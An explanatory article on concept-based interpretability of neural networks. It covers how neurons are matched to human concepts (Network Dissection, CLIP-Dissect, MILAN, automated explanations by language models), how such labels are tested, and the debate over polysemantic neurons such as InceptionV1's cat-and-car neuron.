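# Polysemantic Neurons, Disentangled Representations and the Explanation of Neural Networks by Human Concepts

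## Neurons, directions and concepts

Researchers in concept-based interpretability use familiar concepts, such as "wheel", "red" or "past tense", to try to explain what an artificial neural network computes. This is difficult because a trained network consists of a very large collection of numbers, which a training procedure, rather than a person, adjusted until the network's outputs fitted its data. Someone with access to these numbers can calculate the network's exact output for a given input and still have little idea why the network produces it. An explanation by concepts requires some part of the network to correspond to something a person can name.

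Researchers have looked for that correspondence mainly in single neurons and in disentangled representations. Many neurons, the smallest computing elements, seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of input. In a disentangled representation, separate units carry the separate properties that vary across the data. The extent to which neurons are polysemantic came into public dispute in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the essay argued that the field had misread its own evidence.

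### What a neuron computes

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron takes the numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation. A common choice for f is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no constant outputs 5 for the inputs 3 and 1. For the inputs 1 and 4, the sum is −2, so it outputs 0. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activation depends on the input.

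In image networks the element is often a convolutional filter, which applies one small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of activations. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) count such a filter as a neuron in the broad sense, meaning the smallest part of a network that can represent a concept. Transformer language models, the type behind current chatbots, have their neurons in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model maintains a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each MLP block takes that list as input and adds its output to it.

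### Activation space and directions

A layer of n neurons turns each input into n activations. These activations are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis for each neuron.

A direction in this space is a weighted combination of the neurons. Its value is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. A neuron's own axis is the simplest case, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the rest. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, say that a direction is present in a list of activations when this sum is well above zero. A sum well below zero means that the opposite direction is present. If one direction in a language model stands for "the next word is *review*", its opposite stands for "the next word is not *review*". A ReLU neuron's input weights are a direction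 in the space that feeds it, so the neuron computes how strongly that direction is present and then applies f.

A layer has one axis per neuron but infinitely many directions. Interpreting the axes therefore requires a reason to prefer them over other directions, and the usual reason is the function f.

Without f, each layer would only take weighted sums. One could then rotate a layer's activation space, rotate the next layer's weights to compensate, and get a network with exactly the same outputs. If a is the list of activations, W the next layer's weights and R the rotation, then Wa = (WR⁻¹)(Ra). Nothing in the network's behaviour would distinguish the neuron axes from any other set of perpendicular axes, so a concept would lie along a neuron axis only by coincidence.

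ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have sums of 1 and −1 before the ReLU, their values after it are 1 and 0. We can turn the axes by replacing the two numbers with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Doing this after the ReLU gives (0.71, 0.71), while doing it before gives (0, 1.41). Because the order changes the result, a rotated network no longer computes the same function.

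A set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way is called a privileged basis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that it makes a practical difference. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents", after which it should prefer "are" to "is", and looked for the smallest set of units that preserves this preference when every other unit is set to its average value. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neuron activations inside the MLP blocks, straight after the nonlinearity, than when they were the dimensions of the blocks' outputs, where another weight matrix has already mixed the activations. The researchers hypothesise that the privileged basis causes this difference. That is reasonable, but an MLP block also has more neurons than output dimensions,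 so the comparison alone does not isolate the effect of the nonlinearity. A privileged axis is a good place to look for a human concept, but training may favour features that line up with neurons without producing any neuron that matches such a concept.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

A ReLU neuron's output is either zero or positive. Most recent language models use neurons whose output can also be strongly negative, which makes it harder to say what a neuron responds to.

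A gated neuron has two sets of input weights in place of one. The first yields a gate value g and the second an input value u, and in the common version, SwiGLU, the activation is

a = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Swish is a smoothed ReLU. It is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative, with a shallow dip to about −0.28 in between. The neuron then multiplies its activation a by a third set of weights, its output vector, and adds the product to the residual stream. With g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. A negative activation makes the neuron subtract its output vector instead of adding it. The positive and negative sides are the neuron's two poles. The inputs that make u strongly positive need not share a theme with those that make it strongly negative.

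A negative gate combined with a negative input value also gives a positive activation, though a weak one because the dip is shallow. Two different conditions can therefore lead to the same pole. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) used *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, to record activations for all four combinations of signs while the language model OLMo-7B processed about 20 million tokens of text. They examined one neuron in the final layer whose output vector corresponds closely to the word "again".

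| Gate | Input value | Activation | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | no obvious pattern; the top two fall on "door" and on the end of "volcanoes" |
| positive | negative | negative | the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | negative | weakly positive | "again" is often the correct or a plausible next word, as after "once" |
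| negative | positive | weakly negative | no obvious pattern |

This neuron's activations fell in the second row 67.7 per cent of the time, although its weights had suggested that they would be mostly positive. The readable "again" cases made up 17.34 per cent, and a list of the strongest positive activations, which is what older tools display, would have missed them. The example shows that a neuron's poles can differ but not how often they do, because it is a single neuron picked to demonstrate a tool.

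Which pole of a neuron is positive depends on chance in training. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both the output vector and the weights that produce u, while leaving the gate weights unchanged, does not change the neuron's effect. Some researchers therefore treat the poles as separate items. Arora and colleagues write a plus or minus after each neuron's number, and Cammarata's audit reports results per neuron pole. The choice affects any statistic about readable neurons. A neuron with two clear but unrelated poles counts as one mixed neuron when the unit is the neuron, but as two clean poles when the unit is the pole.

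### Concepts, factors and features

A concept is a category or property that a person can name and recognise, such as "bird", "striped" or "sarcastic". Researchers often use the word more loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition that includes "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea", and describes four kinds of concept found in the literature. Symbolic concepts are attributes that people define in advance, such as having a beak. Textual concepts are phrases taken from a description of a class. Prototypes are typical training examples, or parts of them, that a network encodes in its weights. An unsupervised concept basis is a cluster of samples that the network groups together, and there may be no word for what they share.

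A factor of variation is a property that varies across a dataset and helps to generate the data. A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it.

The same property can be a concept, a factor of variation and a feature, as colour often is, but it can also be only one or two of these. If a network is trained to tell species apart in photographs of birds, "bird" is a concept but not a factor of variation in the data, because every photograph shows one. The angle of the sun is a factor because it varies between photographs and affects how they look, but it is a feature only if the network's activations carry it. A faint regularity in the texture of feathers might be a feature that the network depends on heavily but that no ornithologist has described. Calling a neuron a beak detector therefore implies both that the neuron carries some feature and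 that this feature coincides with what people mean by "beak", and the first claim can be true when the second is false.

The explanation methods that most people meet first don't use concepts. A saliency map, for example, shades an image according to how much each pixel contributed to the network's prediction. If the network classifies a photograph as a parrot, the shading might cover the head, but it doesn't show whether the prediction depended on the curve of the beak, its colour, or the contrast between the head and the sky. Poeta and colleagues give this as a basic reason for using concepts, since the location of the evidence may not reveal what the evidence was. A concept-based explanation would be a rule that connects having a beak with the class "parrot", or the finding that a particular neuron activates for beaks, either of which applies to more than a single photograph.

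Pixel maps have also had technical faults. The same survey cites work in which gradient-based maps could stay the same after researchers randomised the network's weights or data labels, and other work in which simple changes to the data made the importance scores misleading without changing the prediction. Better methods may fix these faults, but they would still produce explanations made of pixels.

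Someone has to supply the concepts used in an explanation, and symbolic concepts generally require a collection of examples that people have labelled. A property that is missing from the list of concepts cannot appear in the explanation, however much the network depends on it. Concepts also do not make saliency maps redundant, because researchers who want to see which part of an image carries a symbolic concept produce something much like a saliency map.

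### One unit or many

Designers of neural networks have long asked whether to give each concept its own unit. In their 1986 chapter on distributed representations, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart contrasted local representations, in which each thing has its own unit, with distributed ones, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. A local scheme is easy to read but gives only n concepts for n units, whereas patterns over n on–off units can distinguish 2ⁿ cases. Arora and colleagues credit Paul Smolensky, also writing in 1986, with the point that the concepts a network computes with need not match its individual neurons. Lee and colleagues see a return to local representation in the concept bottleneck model, whose designers reserve one neuron in a certain layer for each concept on a fixed list. Ordinary training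 imposes no such rule, and researchers who study the resulting networks look for concepts sometimes in single neurons and sometimes in whole layers.

In a simple example, a layer of two neurons receives images of a single figure that varies only in shape and colour. Shape, s, runs from 0 for a circle to 1 for a square, and colour, c, runs from 0 for blue to 1 for red. In case A, the first neuron outputs s and the second outputs c. In case B, the first outputs (s+c)/√2 and the second outputs (s−c)/√2.

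| Image | Case A: neurons 1 and 2 | Case B: neurons 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Blue square | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Red circle | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Red square | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

In case A each neuron has an obvious name. In case B the first neuron gives 0.71 for a blue square and for a red circle, so someone who looked at that neuron alone would find it responding to two images with nothing in common. The layer has still lost no information, because case B is case A with its axes turned. Adding the two activations and dividing by √2 gives back s exactly, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives back c. The distance between any two images is the same in both cases, and a later layer that takes weighted sums can do equally well with either. The layer has two neurons for two properties, so the mixing is not caused by lack of room.

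The exact recovery depends on the second neuron being able to output negative values, as a gated neuron can but a ReLU neuron can't. If each neuron in case B had a ReLU, a red circle and a purple figure midway between circle and square would both give (0.71, 0), and no later layer could distinguish them.

An explanation by labelled neurons attaches a concept to a single neuron. In case A, for example, one could immediately label the second neuron "red". An explanation by separated factors needs units that represent s and c separately, so in case B one would first have to find the two combinations that undo the mixing. A logical explanation is a statement in the vocabulary of some background knowledge, for example that a neuron activates for figures that are red and have corners.

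## How a neuron is matched to a concept and how the match is tested

The example of two neurons for shape and colour listed every image with both of its properties, so anyone could label a neuron "red". No such list exists for a trained network, so researchers run the network on a large collection of inputs, record each neuron's activations and search for the concept whose presence in the inputs best matches its activations. This search nearly always produces a label, because some concept fits better than the others even if none fits well. Researchers therefore need a separate test of how well the label fits.

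### Comparing activations with labelled image regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search for image networks. They assembled a dataset called Broden, whose images carry labels for objects, parts, materials, colours, textures and scenes, most of them pixel by pixel. For each neuron, here a convolutional filter, they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the network on the Broden images and collected the neuron's activation at every position.
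2. They set a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. They enlarged each grid of activations to the size of its image and marked the pixels at or above the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's region, M.
4. For each concept, they compared M with the pixels that carry the concept's label, L, and added up the counts over the dataset.

The score for a neuron and a concept is the intersection over union (IoU):

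IoU = (number of pixels in both M and L) / (number of pixels in M, in L or in both)

The IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. If several concepts passed, they kept the one with the highest IoU.

Suppose the images contain a million pixels, so the neuron's region covers about 5,000. If "lamp" covers 3,000 pixels and 1,000 of those lie in the neuron's region, the union is 5,000 + 3,000 − 1,000 = 7,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.14, so the neuron counts as a lamp detector. If "ceiling" covers 60,000 pixels and shares 2,500 with the region, half of the region lies on ceilings, but the union is 62,500 pixels and the IoU is exactly 0.04, which isn't enough. Even a region entirely on ceilings would score only 0.08, because the fixed threshold keeps the region much smaller than the concept.

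The cut-off is also low. In this example, 308 shared pixels, or about 6 per cent of the neuron's region, would be enough for "lamp". For comparison, the ResNet neurons that Bau and colleagues show as examples on the project's website score between 0.087 and 0.293. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the networks' ranking. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks than as evidence that a particular neuron is devoted to its label.

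They also showed paid raters the 15 image patches that activated a neuron most strongly and asked whether a label described most of them. This test used only neurons for which raters had accepted an earlier description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 82 per cent of the human labels but only 37 per cent of the automatic ones, because Broden had too few labels for the simple patterns found there. More generally, a neuron that tracks a concept missing from Broden will score badly. Mu and Andreas later extended the method to logical combinations of Broden's labels.

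With more than a thousand candidate labels for each neuron, some will fit by chance. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, check for this by shuffling the concept labels among the inputs many times and counting how often the shuffled labels fit a neuron as well as the real ones. They applied the check to TabPFN, a network for tabular data, using hospital emergency records as inputs and diagnostic codes as concepts. Fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons had a significant match that was strong and specific to one code. The other neurons may still be interpretable, because the correction for multiple comparisons is strict and diagnostic codes may be the wrong concepts for this network.

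### Rotating the axes

Labelling neurons makes most sense if they are better places to look for concepts than other directions in the layer. By Bau and colleagues' account, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random weighted combinations of neurons in the higher layers were as interpretable as the neurons themselves. If that is right, concepts turn up along most directions, and finding one on a neuron's axis doesn't show that the axis is special.

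Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They multiplied the activations by a random rotation, which made each new unit a mixture of all 256 neurons. They repeated the labelling procedure on the new units and counted how many concepts had at least one detector. That number fell by 80 per cent, even though the rotation loses no information. Partial rotations reduced it by less.

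This is good evidence that some directions in that layer are easier to interpret than others, and it fits the argument that ReLU makes the neuron axes special. The 2013 observation may still be accurate, since the top images for a random direction could share a theme even if the direction matches no labelled concept across a whole dataset.

The test also does not show whether neurons are the best directions. A random rotation of 256 axes gives each neuron a typical weight of only 1/16 in each new unit, so it blurs any concept that one neuron or a small group carries. A carefully chosen direction could still be easier to interpret than any neuron. The alignment between neurons and concepts also depends on training. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, the network had clearly fewer detectors, although its accuracy was about the same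 (50.5 per cent against 50.0).

### Labels from an open vocabulary

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for labelled pixels. They used CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, which converts an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training gives an image and its own caption similar embeddings. The method requires a set of unlabelled images and a list of candidate words, for which Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. It has three steps:

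1. Multiply the embedding of every image with the embedding of every word (an inner product). This gives a table of how well each word fits each image.
2. Run the images through the network under study and record the neuron's average activation for each one.
3. Choose the word whose column in the table is most similar to the neuron's list of activations.

The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal. Ordinary cosine similarity did badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. The best of the four measures they tried is a refinement of

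log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

where t is the word, B is the set of images that activate the neuron most, and λ is an adjustable weight. The first term is high if the word fits the images in B. The second reduces the advantage of words like "photo", which fit almost any image. In the refined version, an image can belong to B to a degree.

Oikarinen and Weng checked the labels using the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, 267 of the 365 class names appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect gave the exact name for 58 per cent of the neurons for these classes, and Network Dissection for 44 per cent. This is an easy case, since training forces each final-layer neuron to follow a named class. In their evaluation of 500 randomly chosen neurons, the description was a good match for 65.5 per cent.

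MILAN, which Evan Hernandez and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), produces phrases instead of single words. *DeViL* (2023) reports that MILAN was trained on more than 50,000 descriptions by people who saw a neuron's 15 top images, masked to leave only the regions where it activated. A captioning model trained on these descriptions estimates p(d | E), the probability of a description d given a neuron's top images E. A separate language model estimates p(d), the probability of the description in general. According to *MAMI* (2024), MILAN then picks the description that maximizes log p(d | E) − log p(d).

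For example, "objects" might have a probability of 0.2 given the images and 0.1 in general, a ratio of 2. If "dog faces" has a probability of 0.05 given the images and 0.001 in general, its ratio is 50, so MILAN chooses it even though it is the less probable caption. The method still needs human descriptions for training, and *CoSy* (2024) points out that this limits its use on tasks unlike those in its dataset. Oikarinen and Weng, who were comparing it with their own method, found MILAN's labels sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong.

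### Using one language model to explain another

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write and score explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. The idea came from Nick Cammarata, whose 2026 essay on clean networks started the current dispute. GPT-4 first receives text along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation. Given only the explanation and some text, GPT-4 then predicts the neuron's activation on each token, a step called simulation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means they rise and fall exactly together, and a score near 0 means the explanation didn't help GPT-4 predict the activations.

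The researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI announced that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, according to Bau Lab's notes on the work, *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for directions with better scores, adjusting each direction's weights to bring its activation closer to the simulated one. These directions averaged 0.718, better than about 98.5 per cent of the neurons.

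Random directions were less readable than neurons in AlexNet, while optimised directions scored far higher than neurons in GPT-2 XL. These results are compatible because Bau and colleagues never searched for good directions. The figure of 0.718 is somewhat inflated, since the GPT-2 XL researchers selected the directions using the same score they reported.

The numbers are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and larger models gave better explanations and simulations. A low score in 2023 could mean that the neuron was hard to explain, that GPT-4 had missed a good explanation, or that the simulation was poor. The 2026 audits of language models dispute how much of the difficulty lies in the neurons.

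### Precision, recall and correlation

We can treat a label as a prediction that a neuron will activate on inputs that contain the concept and not on others. Precision and recall measure the two ways this prediction can be wrong. Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of inputs activating the neuron that contain the concept.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the difference with six animal pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron in their example activates only on the three pets.

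| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that activates on both dogs and cats, the label "animal" has perfect recall but is too broad, while "dog" and "cat" each have perfect precision but are too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives a similar example from text, a unit that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would have high recall and low precision, while "stop after don't" would have high precision and low recall.

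IoU penalises both mistakes, and so does the F1 score, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). "Dog" has an F1 score of 0.8 and "animal" 0.67. These measures all require a cut-off for when a neuron counts as active, but correlation doesn't, because it compares the activations themselves with the presence of the concept.

### Why the strongest examples can mislead

Perhaps the most common way to check a label is to show raters the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask if the label fits, as Bau and colleagues did. This check measures only recall, because the raters never see inputs that have the concept but leave the neuron inactive.

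Adding a few random texts to those that activate a neuron most strongly rarely exposes a wrong label when the concept is rare. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) considers a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so they fit the label, and only a text with "2001" would expose the error. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. The label will almost always get a perfect score, although its precision on an equal mix of the two years is 0.5.

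Huang and colleagues therefore looked for each kind of error directly. They tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, with an F1 score of 0.56. Random pairs of neurons and explanations had an F1 score of 0. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

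These explanations came from the best 0.6 per cent, so this is a poor result for the method. The test was strict in counting any activation above zero as active. Some errors also come from vague wording. More than 30 per cent of the explanations in the full dataset contain the phrase "related to", and it isn't clear whether a neuron for "pizza and related food items" should activate on cheese.

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for the measures used to match neurons to concepts. Both start with the correct concept for a neuron and a list of the inputs that contain it. The missing labels test randomly deletes about half of these inputs to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give the altered list a lower score in both tests. To pass,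 a measure had to show a noticeable drop for more than 90 per cent of neurons, both in real networks and in simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly.

Of 18 measures, only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC passed. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises precision and recall over all possible cut-offs. Recall never fell in the extra labels test, and precision fell for only 46 per cent of real neurons in the missing labels test. When the researchers added labels, correlation fell for 99.9 per cent of real neurons over uniformly sampled inputs, but for only 60 per cent over a mix of top and random inputs like the one Bills and colleagues used.

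Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a neuron activates on 10 inputs out of 10,000, a label that covers those 10 and another 10 by mistake still has an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a perfect label, but its IoU is 0.5 instead of 1.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient. They also compared the measures on neurons with known concepts, using a scale where 1 means every correct label outranked every incorrect one. Correlation averaged 0.88. Cosine similarity came second at 0.87, though it had failed as a way to choose labels in CLIP-Dissect. Recall averaged 0.67, and correlation with top and random inputs averaged 0.66. Concentrating on strong activations can help to find a candidate label but is a poor way to check it.

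Checking a label across all levels of activation takes many human judgements if people have to assess the inputs. Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, reduces the number needed with importance sampling, which picks informative inputs more often and corrects for the uneven sampling in the calculation. The main study used samples of around 200 inputs, and the expected error in the estimated correlation was still about 20 to 25 per cent, too large to distinguish two labels of similar quality.

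### Making new inputs to fit the label

A correct label for a neuron should also work on inputs that were not used to find it. Huang and colleagues tested labels on newly written sentences, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests them on newly generated images. It first selects neurons with a distinct response, meaning that their 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times the median. It then crops the 20 top images for each neuron to the most active region, sorts the crops into clusters and uses CLIP to choose two candidate concepts for each cluster. An image generator produces pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of the original images do.

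For one neuron in a ResNet-18, for example, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the first concept and 0.98 for the second, so the researchers dropped the first.

For the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the new method has a reported average activation rate of 86.29 per cent, against 57.91 for CLIP-Dissect, 46.10 for MILAN and 45.01 for Network Dissection. However, the researchers discard labels with a below-average activation rate and then recalculate the average from the rest, which is bound to raise it. Without this verification step the average was 72.87 per cent, so the step accounts for nearly half of the lead over CLIP-Dissect. In the final layer, where the correct labels are known, the average similarity between the generated label and the class name was almost the same for the new method (0.791) and CLIP-Dissect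 (0.787) when both used the same list of common words. Filtering out bad labels is useful, but these results give little evidence that the remaining labels are more accurate than those of older methods.

The activation rate is also a form of precision. If a neuron responds to all dogs, pictures of curly-haired dogs will activate it reliably, and the label "curly dense coat" will pass despite being too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues found this weakness in evaluations that rely on generated inputs, because pictures made from a label can't show what else activates the neuron. The generator must also be able to produce the right kind of picture. When Ji and colleagues tested a network trained on satellite images, the activation rate was 75.45 per cent, compared with 84.40 per cent for the same type of network trained on ordinary scenes.

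### Changing the neuron's value

All of these tests concern what activates a neuron, not what the rest of the network does with the activation. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could serve to capitalize the next word or to count sentences. To find out, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and observe the output.

Huang and colleagues copied neuron activations from one input to another. For example, they might give GPT-2 XL the text "The year after 2023 is" but replace a neuron's activation with its value for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the output should change from 2024 to 2001. They designed similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, and changed groups of neurons of various sizes. On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations of them had about as much effect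 as neurons chosen at random, but for numbers their effect was somewhat larger.

Neurons whose activations correlated well with the concept in the test inputs had much more effect. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80 per cent of the total effect. So the concepts were present in the neurons, but the explanations were a poor guide to which ones. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the output in the expected way.

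If several hundred neurons carry information about years, a label for one of them can still describe its activations correctly, even though the others outweigh any change to it. Changing a single neuron can also have a visible effect, particularly close to the output. Ji and colleagues found a neuron in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 that responds mainly to cats' eyes, and when they switched it off, the network's accuracy fell mostly for cats and related species.

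## What makes a neuron polysemantic

A label can fail these tests because someone chose it badly or because no single label fits the neuron. In the second case, the neuron is polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron is usually defined as one that responds to "unrelated" inputs, and much of the disagreement about how many neurons are polysemantic is about what "unrelated" means.

### Which concepts count as unrelated

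Let S be the set of all inputs that push a neuron's activation above a chosen threshold. The neuron is monosemantic if one concept covers nearly all of S and little outside it. It is polysemantic if an accurate description of S needs two or more unrelated concepts joined by "or". If the concepts didn't have to be unrelated, almost every neuron would be polysemantic, since even "dog" amounts to "spaniel or terrier or poodle" and so on. But if any grouping may count as a concept, no neuron is polysemantic, because we could coin a word for "cat face or car front" and say the neuron detects that.

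If the inputs that activate a neuron share a real property, that property should help predict which other inputs activate it. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, gives the example of a neuron that activates for cats and cars and might represent "sleekness". Other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should then activate it too, and if only cats and cars do, the label "sleekness" adds no information to the list of known cases.

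### Cat faces and car fronts

The best-known case is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* later brought the example to a wider audience. The images that activated the neuron most strongly showed these things, which have no obvious property in common. According to AISafety.info, researchers who tested whether similar neurons respond to a shared property such as "sleekness" found that only cats and cars activated them.

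In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now calls this one of the field's misreadings. He looked again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car both contain. IBTimes UK reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an aggregator's summary, adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it.

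By AISafety.info's own criterion, this is good evidence for a shared property. A neuron that detected only cats and cars would not be expected to activate for a pool table. The effect of round shapes also fits a scale from round to pointed better than a list of two objects. A shape is also a legitimate feature for a neuron to detect. *Toy Models of Superposition*, the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues that made superposition the standard explanation of polysemanticity, includes both a left-facing curve and a dog's snout among its examples of clean features in an ideal classifier. The passage is quoted in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

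Neurons in the brain can group objects in a similar way. *Faces, Bodies, Spiders, and Radios*, an article on ScienceBlog.com, describes how Pinglei Bao, working in Doris Tsao's laboratory at Caltech, recorded from a little-understood region of the primate visual cortex. Cells there responded to spiders, helicopters and chairs, which seemed to have nothing in common until he noticed that they all have thin protrusions. The cells showed almost no response to round, smooth objects. This makes a shape detector in InceptionV1 more plausible, though it is not evidence about 4e:55 itself.

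What the striking examples mainly show is that the label "V shape" has good recall. They say less about its precision. The dobermann is awkward here, because its long head also narrows towards the muzzle, so the V must be of a more particular kind than the word suggests. Cat legs need an explanation as well. A fair test would vary the shape and the object separately:

| Image | Activation if the neuron detects V shapes | Activation if it combines cats and cars |
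|---|---|---|
| Cat face, front of an angular car | strong | strong |
| V-shaped flame, corner of a pool table | strong | weak |
| Front of a rounded car | weak | strong |
| Snail's shell | weak | weak |

The rounded car is as informative as the flame, because it could show that being a car is enough to activate the neuron. The size of each activation also matters, because a neuron could add evidence from a V to evidence from fur or headlights. A bare V would then activate it only moderately, and both readings would be partly right.

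Another approach is to examine the neuron's inputs. If the same earlier line and corner detectors activate it for both cats and cars, the neuron is responding to the V shape they share. If cat images activate it through detectors for eyes and fur, and car images through detectors for windscreens and headlights, the neuron is responding to two separate things. PURE, a method from 2024, looks for separate input circuits of this kind.

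Cammarata's position has also become more moderate. According to Head Topics, he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. He reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If he is right, this network routinely groups objects by shape. The claim that 4e:55 combines cats and cars arbitrarily now looks weak, but "V-shape detector" still needs a precision test, as any label does.

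### Letters in disguise

Cammarata's second example, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, is a neuron in a large language model that activated mostly on the letters "pr", but also on apparent gibberish from web addresses and on some Bengali text. He connected the gibberish and the Bengali to "pr" as well, after first thinking he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. The gibberish was Base64, an encoding that rewrites data using 64 ordinary characters, and when he decoded it he found words with "pr". He found the connection in the Bengali text by translating it.

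What these inputs have in common is not visible in the encoded text. In Base64, "price" becomes cHJpY2U=, while "/price" becomes L3ByaWNl, because the encoding works on blocks of three characters and the slash shifts every letter by one place. The inputs therefore seem to fall into several unrelated groups until the reader decodes them and finds a single group.

This explanation is attractive but could easily be mistaken, because "pr" is a common pair of letters in English and some long encoded addresses will contain it by chance. A useful test is whether the neuron stays inactive on encoded addresses without "pr". Another is to move "pr" to different places in the three-character block. A neuron that activates for only one of the resulting encoded strings may depend on a few memorised character sequences, while one that activates for all of them responds to something closer to the decoded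 letters.

### A character's photograph, drawing and name

CLIP, the model of images and texts that several labelling methods rely on, has neurons that group inputs by meaning and largely ignore appearance. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes many of them. The most famous, neuron 244 in CLIP's second-to-last layer, responds to Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, photographs of spiders and an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with a human patient's brain cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. They contrasted both with a person detector in InceptionV1 that responds to faces.

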